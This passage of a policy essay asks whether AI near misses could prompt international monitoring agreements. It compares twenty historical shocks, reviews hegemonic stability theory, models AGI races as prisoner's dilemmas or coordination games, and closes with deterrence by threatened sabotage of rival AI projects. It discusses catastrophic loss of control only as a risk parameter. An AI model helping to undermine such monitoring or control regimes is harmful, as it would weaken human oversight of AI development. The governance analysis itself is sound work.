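The Paris Call came 111 days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the break-in. Negotiators agreed on the two nuclear accident conventions the same number of days after Chernobyl. The Call and the conventions both reached only level 1, but the conventions were binding.

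The comparison with Chernobyl is a little unfair, because Chernobyl's fallout crossed borders. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both based in the United States, and few people elsewhere had reason to feel harmed by the attack. Three Mile Island is a closer match, since it too changed domestic practice without producing a treaty. The speed of the American measures gives some support to the view that governments don't need a larger shock before they act, but only for domestic rules.

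Guterres's request for a framework could lead to advance drafting like the IAEA's after Three Mile Island, starting with a common definition of a serious incident and rules on whom to tell. His term expires at the end of the year, and as of late November governments had not chosen the successor who would have to pursue the request.

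## Near misses that changed nothing, and what separates them from those that did

Lists of warning shots mostly contain events that people remember, which tend to be the ones that led to treaties. The Option Space chose its cases partly because they were well documented and came up often in debates about AI governance. Studying only such cases would make near misses look more effective than they are. Several events since 1977 were alarming but led to no treaty, often because governments hid them, denied them or disagreed about what had happened.

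### Nuclear false alarms

*Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) describes 13 occasions between 1962 and 2002 when a country came close to using nuclear weapons. Several were false alarms.

At about three in the morning on 9 November 1979, an aide telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to say the Soviet Union had launched about 250 missiles at the United States. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from ringing the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) takes this account from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former CIA director. Software simulating an attack had somehow reached the live display at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missiles. According to documents the Archive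 published later, the screens showed 1,400 missiles, and eight minutes later NORAD concluded that an attack was under way.

The story reached the newspapers within days, but officials misled at least one reporter about how seriously they had taken the alarm. The New York Times wrote that nobody had thought the alarm urgent enough to tell senior leaders. This especially worried the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, who wrote secretly to Carter that the false signal was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The American reply called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable", although American officials had caused at least some of the inaccuracy. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, thought the reply insulting and was disturbed by his colleagues' "complacency" about false alarms.

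More false alarms followed in June 1980, and the Pentagon blamed a faulty 46-cent chip. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, warned Carter that another malfunction might cause another alarm, but said that "human safeguards" would prevent anything irreversible. NORAD had learned something since November, when it launched fighters, because this time it launched none. But the United States and the Soviet Union made no new agreement. They had already promised in 1971 to notify each other if their warning systems detected something that might start a war.

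Early on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, expected a real attack to be much larger, so he reported a false alarm, as Chatham House's *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (2016) describes. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the warning. Engineers corrected the software, but the incident stayed secret until the early 1990s, according to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*. Specialists still disagree about how dangerous the incident was, because Petrov's superiors would probably have waited for radar to confirm an attack.

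The false alarm of 25 January 1995 became public almost at once. Russian radar crews saw a rocket rising from Norway, and President Boris Yeltsin activated his nuclear briefcase. The rocket carried instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crews. Chatham House compares this incident with those of 1983 to see how international relations affect responses to such warnings. Relations were much better in 1995 than in 1983, which probably made an innocent explanation easier to believe. In June 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a centre in Moscow for sharing warning data, partly to prevent such mistakes, but the centre never opened.

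Chatham House argues that secrecy also makes it harder for the organisations involved to learn from their mistakes. In 2007, after the mishandling of six nuclear warheads became public, the US Air Force changed its procedures and began putting placards on weapons in storage. Openness led to a practical improvement in that case, but only within one country's air force.

### An influenza strain and an anthrax leak

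In 1977 an influenza strain that had disappeared twenty years earlier began to spread in China and the Soviet Union, then worldwide. It mainly infected people under about 26, because older people had been exposed to it before. It was a mild pandemic, though one common estimate is 700,000 deaths. Geneticists soon found that the virus was almost identical to samples from around 1950. Influenza changes constantly as it spreads, so somebody had probably kept this strain in a freezer.

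In 1978, scientists advising the WHO considered whether a laboratory accident had caused the outbreak. They dismissed the idea because the laboratories concerned said they had not worked with the strain recently or had never kept it. Many researchers now think a vaccine trial is a more likely cause. A Chinese virologist later told an American colleague that the trial had involved several thousand military recruits, but no government has confirmed this. The incident could have been a strong argument for international rules on handling dangerous viruses, but by the time researchers widely accepted that people had caused it, the outbreak was long over and the evidence was mostly hearsay.

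In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government concealed the cause and blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly questioned this explanation in March 1980, during the first review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet government kept to its account, and some American scientists found it plausible when Soviet doctors presented it to them in 1988. Yeltsin admitted military responsibility in 1992. Two years later, American and Russian researchers showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on a single day.

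A prompt admission would have shown members, just as they were reviewing how well the convention worked, that a founding member was violating it, and few arguments for inspectors could have been stronger. Instead, members agreed in 1986 to exchange voluntary reports, including on unusual outbreaks. In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States went much further and promised one another access to any non-military biological site. That promise owed at least as much to defectors from the Soviet programme as to Sverdlovsk, and the visits stopped within a few years.

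### Able Archer and the INF Treaty

Able Archer was a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Historians disagree about whether it nearly caused a war and whether it helped bring about the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987.

Since 1981 Soviet intelligence officers had been looking for signs that the West was preparing a first strike. Able Archer used new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and some participants mistakenly called bomber flights "strikes". The National Security Archive notes that such details matched warning signs on the Soviet list. During the exercise Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief, heard of unusual Soviet activity and advised against raising the alert level. He learned afterwards that units of the Soviet 4th Air Army had been preparing for immediate use of nuclear weapons, according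 to Insider's *A NATO war game had the Soviet Union readying for nuclear war* (2021). Perroots later wrote that he was not sure what he would have advised if he had known.

In 1990 a presidential advisory board concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". Its report stayed secret until 2015 (The World, *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983*, 2015). Soviet papers published by the National Security Archive (2018) confirm that senior officials feared a first strike, though to varying degrees.

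Other evidence suggests that the danger was smaller. A 1984 US intelligence estimate found that Soviet leaders did not expect war soon. Moscow may have feigned some of its alarm because it wanted to stop NATO from deploying new missiles in Western Europe. The National Security Archive quotes the CIA's acting director, John McMahon, as pointing out that Soviet leaders had previously used international tension to mobilise their people. Historians have found no evidence that Moscow was about to attack. Still, an alert involving nuclear aircraft carries some risk of accident or misjudgement even if nobody intends to start a war.

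The case that the scare changed President Reagan's mind depends largely on his own words and his advisers' memories. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer spying for Britain, had reported that Soviet leaders really feared an American attack. In Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021), Robert McFarlane, then national security adviser, recalled of Reagan that "it did bother him" that they could believe this. On 18 November, a week after the exercise, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that somebody ought to reassure them. In January 1984 he gave a more conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union.

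But the diary entry does not mention Able Archer, and Reagan was already thinking about nuclear war for other reasons. In October he had watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and found it deeply depressing. His secretary of state, George Shultz, had been urging talks with Moscow for most of the year. Reagan had also proposed abolishing the missiles in question in November 1981, two years before the exercise.

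The Soviet side needed to change more. Its negotiators walked out of the missile talks on 23 November 1983, less than two weeks after Able Archer ended, because the new American missiles were arriving in West Germany. The talks resumed in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, and succeeded after he stopped insisting on limits to American missile defence. Able Archer may well have made Reagan readier to trust Gorbachev, but it probably did little more.

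The INF Treaty provided for unusually thorough inspections. Each country let the other's inspectors visit the missile bases and support sites on an agreed list, some of them at short notice, and watch the destruction of nearly 2,700 missiles. Inspectors also lived beside one missile factory in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, and checked what left the gates for up to thirteen years. This is level 3, because the inspectors went only to declared sites. The United States had originally demanded inspections anywhere and at any time. Gorbachev had dropped the usual Soviet objection to inspection, but in August 1987, when Moscow seemed willing to agree to the American demand, Washington withdrew it because it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own secret facilities.

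### Why people shrug off near misses

Psychological experiments suggest that even a public near miss may not frighten people. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and NASA employees and contractors read about a project manager who had skipped safety checks before launching a spacecraft. The manager made the same decisions in all three versions of the story, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or ran into a problem caused by a design flaw and was saved by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and the failed manager differently from both.

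In further experiments, people who knew about an earlier near miss were more likely to choose a risky option than people who did not. They felt safer, though they did not necessarily think failure had become less likely.

Flood and hurricane experiments produced much the same result. In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) asked members of the public and specialists in risk and natural disasters to make decisions about imaginary hazards. Those who had escaped a flood by chance bought less insurance, and some bought none. Those who had escaped a hurricane were less willing to evacuate when the next one approached. Expertise did not remove the effect, according to Newswise's *Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security*.

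How people respond to a near miss depends heavily on how it is described. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, tested two ways of presenting the same near miss in decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw the event as a disaster that did not occur took more risks afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls the first kind "resilient", because it seems to prove that the system works, and the second "vulnerable". Repeating the statistics may not help much, since people with different experiences will interpret the same numbers differently.

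Evidence from real storms is more mixed. In 1996 Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina after many residents had evacuated. Dillon cites a study that found the miss made little difference to their decisions when Hurricane Fran threatened the same coast weeks later. Bakkensen, Ding and Ma cite research on a county that narrowly escaped a hurricane, where prices of homes in flood zones fell by 19 per cent relative to other homes. This may have been a vulnerable near miss, because buyers could see the damage nearby. They also cite two studies of areas that storms hit, in which prices recovered after four to six years. The Additional Protocol took about six years to negotiate, so the fear that prompts a treaty of that kind may fade before negotiations end.

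These experiments studied individuals, and governments employ specialists to remember what went wrong. But Tinsley argues that organisations also often fail to learn from near misses, partly for the same psychological reasons. The false alarm of 1979 fits this well. Brown treated it as evidence that human safeguards worked, while Brezhnev saw it as a disaster that had almost happened. Dillon notes that researchers have yet to study what a group decides when its members disagree like this. Any negotiation over an AI near miss would probably involve such a disagreement, and the country where the incident began would have the strongest motive to see it as proof of resilience.

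### Twenty shocks compared

The ozone hole also belongs in the comparison because The Option Space treats it as a model of success. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Industry lobbying delayed regulation for about a decade. In May 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The protocol is at level 2 because states report their own production and trade. They have since phased out 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances from 1990 levels.

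The table counts months from the shock to the adoption of a binding international text. "None" means that no new binding text followed.

| Shock | Harm | Known at the time? | Cause agreed? | Solution ready? | Who led? | Months to text | Level, and did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, 1945 | Catastrophe | Yes | Yes | Partly | United States | None | 0 |
| Cuba, 1962 | Near miss | Mostly | Yes | Yes | US, USSR, Britain | 8 (hotline), 9 (test ban) | 1 (hotline), 0 (test ban); yes |
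| Influenza, 1977 | Mild pandemic | Not its origin | No | No | Nobody | None | 0 |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Near miss | Yes | Yes | No | IAEA | None | 0 |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | At least 66 deaths | Partly | No | No | United States | None | 0 |
| NORAD alarm, 1979 | Near miss | Partly | Mostly | Partly | Nobody | None | 0 |
| Petrov alarm, 1983 | Near miss, disputed | No | In Moscow only | No | Nobody | None | 0 |
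| Able Archer, 1983 | Near miss, disputed | No | No | Partly | Reagan, Gorbachev | 49, if it counts | 3; until 2019 |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Gradual damage | Yes | Mostly | Partly | UN, United States | 28 | 2; yes |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Disaster | Within days | On the source | Yes | IAEA | 5, then 98 | 1, then 2; yes |
| Iraq, 1991 | Near miss | After the war | Yes | Partly | US, IAEA | About 70 | 4; where accepted |
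| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Near miss, disputed | Yes | Yes | Partly | US, Russia | 64 | 1 on paper; never used |
| September attacks, 2001 | Nearly 3,000 deaths | Yes | Yes | Yes | Security Council | Under 1 | 2; yes |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | 5 deaths | Yes | No | Yes, but rejected | Nobody | None | 0 |
| SARS, 2003 | 774 deaths | Late | Yes | Mostly | WHO | 26 | 2; yes |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Disaster | Yes | Yes | Partly | IAEA, Switzerland | None | 0 |
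| Ebola, 2014 | About 11,300 deaths | Late | Yes | Rules in force | WHO | None | 0 |
| COVID-19, 2020 | About 7 million deaths | Yes | Not on its origin | Partly | WHO | 52, then 64 | 2; partly in force |
| Claude Mythos, 2026 | None | Yes | Mostly | No | Nobody | None | 0 |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Data breach | Within days | On the source | No | France, UN | None | 0, or 1 with the voluntary Paris Call |

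Nine of the twenty shocks led to a binding text, but two of those cases are doubtful. Able Archer may have had little to do with the INF Treaty, and the centre planned after the Norwegian rocket incident never opened.

The texts adopted fastest were not very intrusive. Those adopted within a year, after Cuba, Chernobyl and the attacks of 2001, reached level 2 at most. The INF Treaty took 49 months to reach level 3, and the Latin American treaty that followed Cuba took about 52. The Additional Protocol took about 70 months to reach level 4. No states in these cases agreed to inspections of one another in less than four years. Inspectors entered Iraq within weeks, but under terms imposed on a defeated country. Slow negotiations don't guarantee inspectors, as those after COVID-19 showed.

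### Testing the five conditions

The Option Space proposes that a warning shot is more likely to lead to an international agreement if five conditions are already in place: an existing institution, a clear cause, harm across borders, aligned political interests and a ready solution.

An institution was available after most of the successes, but also after many of the failures. The WHO, for example, could have hosted treaty talks after the influenza of 1977. An institution is therefore not enough, but it probably saves a lot of time. The two fastest texts came from the Security Council and the IAEA. The test ban needed no such institution, because American, Soviet and British negotiators had already been meeting for four years.

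Uncertainty about the cause seems to have hindered reform after Sverdlovsk, the 1977 influenza and the anthrax letters. Yet governments agreed on the causes of the Ebola outbreak and the Fukushima accident without adopting new treaties, and they wrote a pandemic agreement while disputing the origin of COVID-19. How much they need to agree on depends on what the treaty is for. Knowing the source of the radiation was enough for the Chernobyl conventions, but governments needed to know in detail how Iraq had deceived inspectors to design the Additional Protocol.

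Harm across borders explains the outcomes in the whole table less well than it explained those of the reactor accidents. The 1977 influenza spread around the world and led to nothing. Iraq's unfinished bomb led to the most intrusive text in the table, although it had harmed nobody. A threat that many governments share may be enough to prompt action, even if it has done no damage. This is mildly encouraging for AI, because it suggests that governments can sometimes agree to inspections before anyone has died.

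Political alignment looks like the best predictor mostly because people judge it afterwards, when a signed treaty already shows that governments' interests were aligned closely enough to sign it. A fairer test would use evidence from before the shock. Kennedy and Macmillan had proposed the limited test ban two months before the Cuban crisis, and Reagan had proposed abolishing intermediate-range missiles two years before Able Archer. In both cases at least one important government already wanted roughly what it later got. In 2001, by contrast, the United States had rejected biological weapons inspections before the anthrax letters arrived, and it still opposed them afterwards.

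Governments tend to act faster when a solution already exists. They adopted the rules on terrorist financing and nuclear accidents within months, drawing on existing texts. But readiness is easy to exaggerate in hindsight. The Option Space states that the chemical company DuPont had already developed profitable substitutes for CFCs when the ozone hole appeared. DuPont had done research, but it did not announce that it would stop making CFCs until March 1988, six months after the Montreal Protocol. The treaty seems to have helped create the market that made the substitutes worth producing.

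The table suggests adding publicity to the list. With the possible exception of Able Archer, no event that governments concealed or successfully denied led to a binding text while it was still hidden. The Option Space could hardly have found this, because all of its main cases were famous. Publicity is not sufficient, since the whole world knew about Hiroshima and Fukushima.

Twenty hand-picked cases cannot show how much each condition matters. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, which is more than the number of cases. The cases also influenced one another. Negotiators after Chernobyl used drafts prompted by Three Mile Island, and the rules in force when COVID-19 arrived had been written after SARS. The judgements in the table come from people who already know what happened, which makes it tempting to call a solution "ready" because somebody used it. The Option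 Space describes its own list as "a rough map of what might matter, not a predictive model".

A small sample can disprove sweeping claims. Iraq refutes the idea that states accept intrusive rules only after harm has crossed borders, and Fukushima refutes the idea that a major disaster and a capable institution always produce a treaty. The sample cannot be used to estimate how likely the next near miss is to lead to an agreement, because nobody knows how many near misses there have been. The Petrov alarm became known only after the Soviet Union fell, and other governments and companies may have kept similar secrets.

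## Whether states could agree without a dominant power

The Baruch Plan failed even though the United States had a nuclear monopoly, and the INF Treaty succeeded between two evenly matched superpowers. Both cases fit poorly with the well-known theory that international cooperation depends on a hegemon. If the theory is still right, even a frightening near miss would probably not lead to intrusive monitoring of AI, because there may be no country strong enough to impose it.

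### Theories of cooperation with and without a hegemon

The economist Charles Kindleberger gave the theory its classic form in the 1970s while trying to explain why the Great Depression was so severe. A stable world economy is a public good. Every country benefits from it whether or not it helps provide it, so each would like to leave the job to others. Kindleberger argued that the world gets too little of such a good unless one country is large enough to gain from providing it alone. Britain did this in the late nineteenth century and the United States did it after 1945. Between the wars, Britain was no longer able to, and the United States was not yet willing to take over.

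Protection from an AI catastrophe is also a public good. A country could refuse inspectors and still be safer because its neighbours accepted them.

In *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, the political scientist Duncan Snidal (1985) separates two versions of the theory. A benevolent hegemon pays for the public good itself, while a coercive one makes other countries contribute. Benevolence would not achieve much for monitoring, because other countries would value their secrets just as much if a rich country paid the inspectors' salaries.

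Snidal also objects that the theory works only if countries cannot act collectively, though they often can. A few large states may each gain enough from cooperation to keep contributing, as long as they can see the others contributing. Joanne Gowa lists this among the three main objections to the theory in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* (2011, first printed in 1989). Another is that the goods in question are often not fully public, because countries can exclude outsiders from them. Exclusion could help with AI, since countries that make advanced chips could sell them only to buyers who accept inspections.

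In *The demand for international regimes*, Robert Keohane (1982) sought to supplement hegemonic stability theory by asking why governments want international institutions. He argued that institutions make agreements easier to negotiate and help governments check whether others are complying. He later added that governments which expect to deal with one another for many years have reason to cooperate even after the hegemon that built the institutions has declined. This gives more reason to expect existing institutions, such as the IAEA, to last than to expect states to create an AI inspectorate.

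*From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* combines the two replies, arguing that a few great powers can act as a "group hegemon" only if an institution shapes their behaviour. Otherwise they face the usual obstacles of mistrust, poor information and the temptation to break promises.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney thinks states could restrain one another without merging. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, contrast his view with that of writers who concluded after 1945 that only a world state could control nuclear weapons. Under Deudney's approach, states would keep their most destructive weapons in control systems that could be unlocked only if several separate authorities agreed. An equivalent for AI might be a data centre that could not start a very large training run without the approval of several governments. Alexander Wendt,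 whom Jebari and Adler also discuss, does expect a world state, but in about 200 years, which is far too late to help with AI.

### Who led after earlier shocks

The historical cases give more support to Keohane and Snidal than to Kindleberger, with one important exception.

| Who led | Result | Level |
|---|---|---|
| United States, with a nuclear monopoly | Baruch Plan, 1946 | 0 |
| United States, after winning a war | Inspections in Iraq, 1991 | 4, by force |
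| United States and the IAEA | Additional Protocol, 1997 | 4, where accepted |
| Rival great powers | Hotline, 1963 | 1 |
| Rival great powers | Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 0 |
| Rival great powers | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 3, for other states |
| Rival great powers | INF Treaty, 1987 | 3, for themselves |
| Five Latin American presidents | Treaty of Tlatelolco, 1967 | 3, with some level 4 powers |
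| Security Council | Resolutions 1373 and 1540 | 2 |
| IAEA or WHO | Rules after Chernobyl, SARS and COVID-19 | 1 or 2 |

A dominant state was not enough to secure agreement in 1946, and the INF and Tlatelolco treaties show that countries can agree to inspections of declared sites without one. But the two strongest level 4 results came in the 1990s, when the United States had no serious rival, and the only country forced to accept inspectors had just lost a war. Kindleberger's theory therefore seems strongest when a state that refuses has to be forced to comply, and weakest when states agree willingly.

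The cases can only be sorted roughly, because the United States took part in almost all of them and smaller countries often had the idea first. Even so, the superpowers agreed on inspecting other states nineteen years before they accepted inspections of each other.

Agreement is easier when few countries lead in AI. If only the United States and China can train the most capable models, Snidal's small group needs just two members. But these two are also competing with each other for the lead in AI, which makes agreement harder.

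### Why a greater danger may not slow a race

The finance scholar David Tan argues that two competitors may not slow down even when they understand that their race could end in disaster. His paper, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all human mental work.

The country that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. Their expected payoffs are:

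- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

V is the value of the AGI, I is the leader's investment, and S is the share of the benefits that goes to the follower. The chance that the system is safe is π. If it is unsafe, each country suffers damage D, whoever built it.

A country will race whenever its payoff from leading exceeds its payoff from following. Each country therefore tries to deploy before its rival when V is above I ÷ [(1 − 2S)π]. The size of the catastrophe does not affect this threshold, because the term (1 − π)D appears in both payoffs and cancels out.

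Suppose V is 20, I is 10, the follower gets nothing (S = 0), and the system has a 0.8 chance of being safe. A warning shot then convinces both governments that a catastrophe would cause damage of 100 rather than 25.

| | D = 25 | D = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from leading | +1 | −14 |
| Payoff from following | −5 | −20 |
| Advantage of leading | 6 | 6 |
| Value of V above which countries race | 12.5 | 12.5 |
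| Value of V above which leading is worthwhile in itself | 18.75 | 37.5 |

After the warning shot, both countries expect to lose heavily, but leading still leaves a country 6 better off than following. Tan calls the gap between the last two rows the "suicide region", because countries in it deploy a system they expect to harm them. The gap grows from 6.25 to 25 as the danger increases.

Nuclear deterrence differs from the AGI race because a country that decides not to launch a first strike normally survives, and so loses nothing by holding back. The damage from a war counts only against attacking, so a more destructive war makes an attack less attractive. In the AGI race, a country that waits can still be destroyed by its rival's mistake.

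Tan concludes that a warning shot will not slow the race unless it leads governments to change the payoffs, and suggests two ways to do this. A developer could be required to pay a large deposit, which it would lose if it deployed a system without an independent safety certificate. Or the winner could share the benefits. With the numbers above, promising the follower 25 per cent when D is 25, or 40 per cent when D is 100, would remove the incentive to deploy before doing so was in the two countries' joint interest.

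Both remedies depend on enforcement, which is the problem they are supposed to solve. Someone would have to hold a superpower's deposit and be able to keep it if the superpower broke the agreement. The promise to share is hard to believe because the model assumes that the winner will dominate the loser completely, and so could break the promise without fear. A hegemon could enforce either arrangement, but countries without one would have to find another way.

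### Adding the possibility of restraint

The result depends on comparing only two outcomes for each country, leading and following, and in both of them somebody deploys. The calculation below adds a third outcome, not in Tan's model, in which both countries hold back, can verify that the other is doing so, and get a payoff of 0. It also assumes that if both race, each has an even chance of leading.

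| | D = 25 | D = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 each | 0 each |
| One deploys and the other holds back | +1 and −5 | −14 and −20 |
| Both race | −2 each | −17 each |

When D is 25, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. If its rival holds back, it gains 1 instead of 0, and if its rival races, it expects to lose 2 instead of 5. Yet both would do better if neither raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and monitoring alone would not solve it, because each side would still want to cheat even if it knew the other was honest.

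When D is 100, a country that is sure its rival will hold back prefers to hold back too, since deploying alone would leave it 14 worse off. It would still race if it expected its rival to. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Reliable monitoring could be enough to sustain an agreement without a hegemon to punish cheating, because each country needs only good enough evidence that the other is not cheating.

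The change happens at D = 30. Just above that point, a country needs very good evidence that its rival is holding back. At D = 35, it should hold back only if it is at least 75 per cent sure that its rival is doing the same, but at D = 100 about 18 per cent is enough. A more frightening warning shot could therefore make even mediocre monitoring useful. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because they treat losing the race as a payoff of zero. If domination by a safe winner gave the loser −10 instead, the required confidence at D = 100 would rise to about a third.

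*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, reaches much the same conclusion with a different model. Two countries choose between normal and accelerated development. The first to build AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the slower country has a chance x of winning, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c.

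A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is its extra chance of winning multiplied by the difference in value between winning and losing. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is greater than the shared cost c, and a coordination game if it is smaller. If winning is worth A = 100, losing is worth B = 20, and the slower country's chance of winning is x = 0.25, the gain is 0.25 × 80 = 20. A shock that made both governments put the shared cost above 20 would then make restraint stable. The shared cost affects their choice because they can avoid it by holding back together.

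Tan attributes the difference between the models to timing. In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, governments can still choose whether to race, whereas in Tan's model the race has begun and each country assumes its rival is accelerating. After a near miss, governments could be in either position. They would be closer to the RAND model if they could stop and prove that they had. Whether they could do so is a practical question about monitoring that the algebra can't settle.

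Restraint does not depend on extreme assumptions. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calculates that if doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, restraint becomes stable once the chance of doom reaches 10 per cent. The remaining difficulty is then "verification and assurance".

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also considers races in which one country is ahead. In one version of its model, the winner takes everything and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the countries are equally matched, a joint pause is stable once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If one country has a 73 per cent chance of winning, it will agree to pause when that ratio is only 0.4, but its rival will not agree until the ratio reaches 2.8. A shock that frightened both equally could therefore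 persuade the leader to pause while its rival kept racing, much as Stalin kept racing after Hiroshima.

Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly fear losing control, and cite expert letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes founded after the Bletchley summit. But the polls are better evidence about voters than about governments, and the later renaming of the British and American institutes is evidence against their view.

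Keohane's hope that repeated dealings will encourage honesty is less realistic when one side may win for good. Abraham and colleagues study this by having countries choose a fixed strategy for many rounds, any of which may produce AGI. Suppose the gain from accelerating alone exceeds the shared cost by 10. If the chance of AGI is 10 per cent in each round, restraint is stable as long as its ordinary benefits are worth about 1.1 more per round than those of accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, they have to be worth 10 more. Countries would therefore have much less reason to be patient if a warning shot came when AGI was close.

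Monitoring can make the last stage of a race to AGI more dangerous. Tan expects it to calm the race while both countries know that neither is close. Once inspectors report that one is nearly finished, the other may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing. Governments would do better to begin monitoring early and agree beforehand on what happens when a country gets close.

### Beliefs about the rival

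The calculations so far assume that each country considers its rival's AI as safe as its own, but rivals seldom do. If D is 100 and a government gives its own system a 0.8 chance of being safe but its rival's only 0.7, its expected loss is still 14 if it leads but rises to 30 if it follows. The advantage of leading therefore rises from 6 to 16.

Tan calls the additional 10 a "saviour premium". It is the danger, D, multiplied by the difference in perceived safety, so it grows as people become more afraid. At D = 25 it would be 2.5. With D at 100, the value of V above which a country races falls from 12.5 to 0, so it would deploy a worthless system just to keep its rival from deploying first. The most frightened government could therefore be the most eager to race, and both governments can believe they are the careful one.

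Tan notes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all defended their companies' pursuit of powerful AI partly by arguing that someone less responsible would otherwise build it first. A near miss could strengthen this argument if it happened in one country and another country took it as proof of the first's carelessness.

Mutual restraint would still be better than either outcome, since its value is 0. But a government that feared its rival's system this much would want to be about 36 per cent sure that the rival was holding back before holding back too, which is twice as sure as it needed to be earlier. An inspection agreement would have to provide that extra confidence just when the incident had damaged trust.

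Sharing safety research could reduce the problem without inspectors. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, recommend this because no country gains when its rival loses control of an AI. They note that the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which are locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. If rival countries had equally safe AI systems, the saviour premium would vanish.

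Shared research would make catastrophe less likely if the countries raced, but it could also revive the race. At D = 100, raising both countries' chance of safety from 0.8 to 0.92 would make deploying alone worth +0.4, so each would again be tempted to cheat.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They see little of the secrecy that surrounded early nuclear programmes, and they argue that American companies and officials have done most to promote the idea of a race. China's intentions are hard to judge from outside. But in a coordination game, a government that is convinced its rival is racing has good reason to race too, even if it is mistaken.

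### Attackers and uncooperative states

All these models concern governments that want to avoid a catastrophe but might cause one by accident. They leave out people who want to cause one, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual". For these people, a larger D is a reason to go ahead, so neither restraint between governments nor fear of the consequences would stop them.

Governments need to agree on more than a halt to training larger models. If two countries stopped, they would still have to police the models that already existed, and so would every other country where an attacker could work.

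A government might refuse to take part because it cannot afford the policing or does not trust the inspectors. It might also profit from refusing, because technology companies tend to look for countries with looser rules, as Chesterman notes. The models have only two players and do not include such a state. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding players would shrink the range of conditions in which a moratorium is stable.

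The great powers' interests overlap more in stopping private attackers than in the race itself. Washington and Beijing could jointly deny advanced chips to countries that refused monitoring, or have the Security Council order every state to police AI misuse, as it did for weapons of mass destruction in Resolution 1540. The two would then act as the group hegemon without needing to trust each other much. But this could leave their own laboratories uninspected, and an attacker could get a dangerous model from one of them through a leak or a dishonest employee.

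Governments also depend on companies, which the models leave out. States can control chips, electricity and markets, and can compel firms to obey the law. But Chesterman points out that a few companies decide what to build, how quickly, and with what safeguards, and have much of the expertise that effective rules require. Two presidents could sincerely agree to hold back and still not know whether their own companies were complying.

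### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a way for rival states to keep one another in check without a dominant power or a treaty. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under this proposal, if any state aggressively tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project.

AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a country that builds superintelligence threatens its rivals' security if it keeps control of it, and everybody's if it loses control. Rivals have a motive to interfere in both cases, for example through cyberattacks, and the threat of interference alone might be enough to stop the project.

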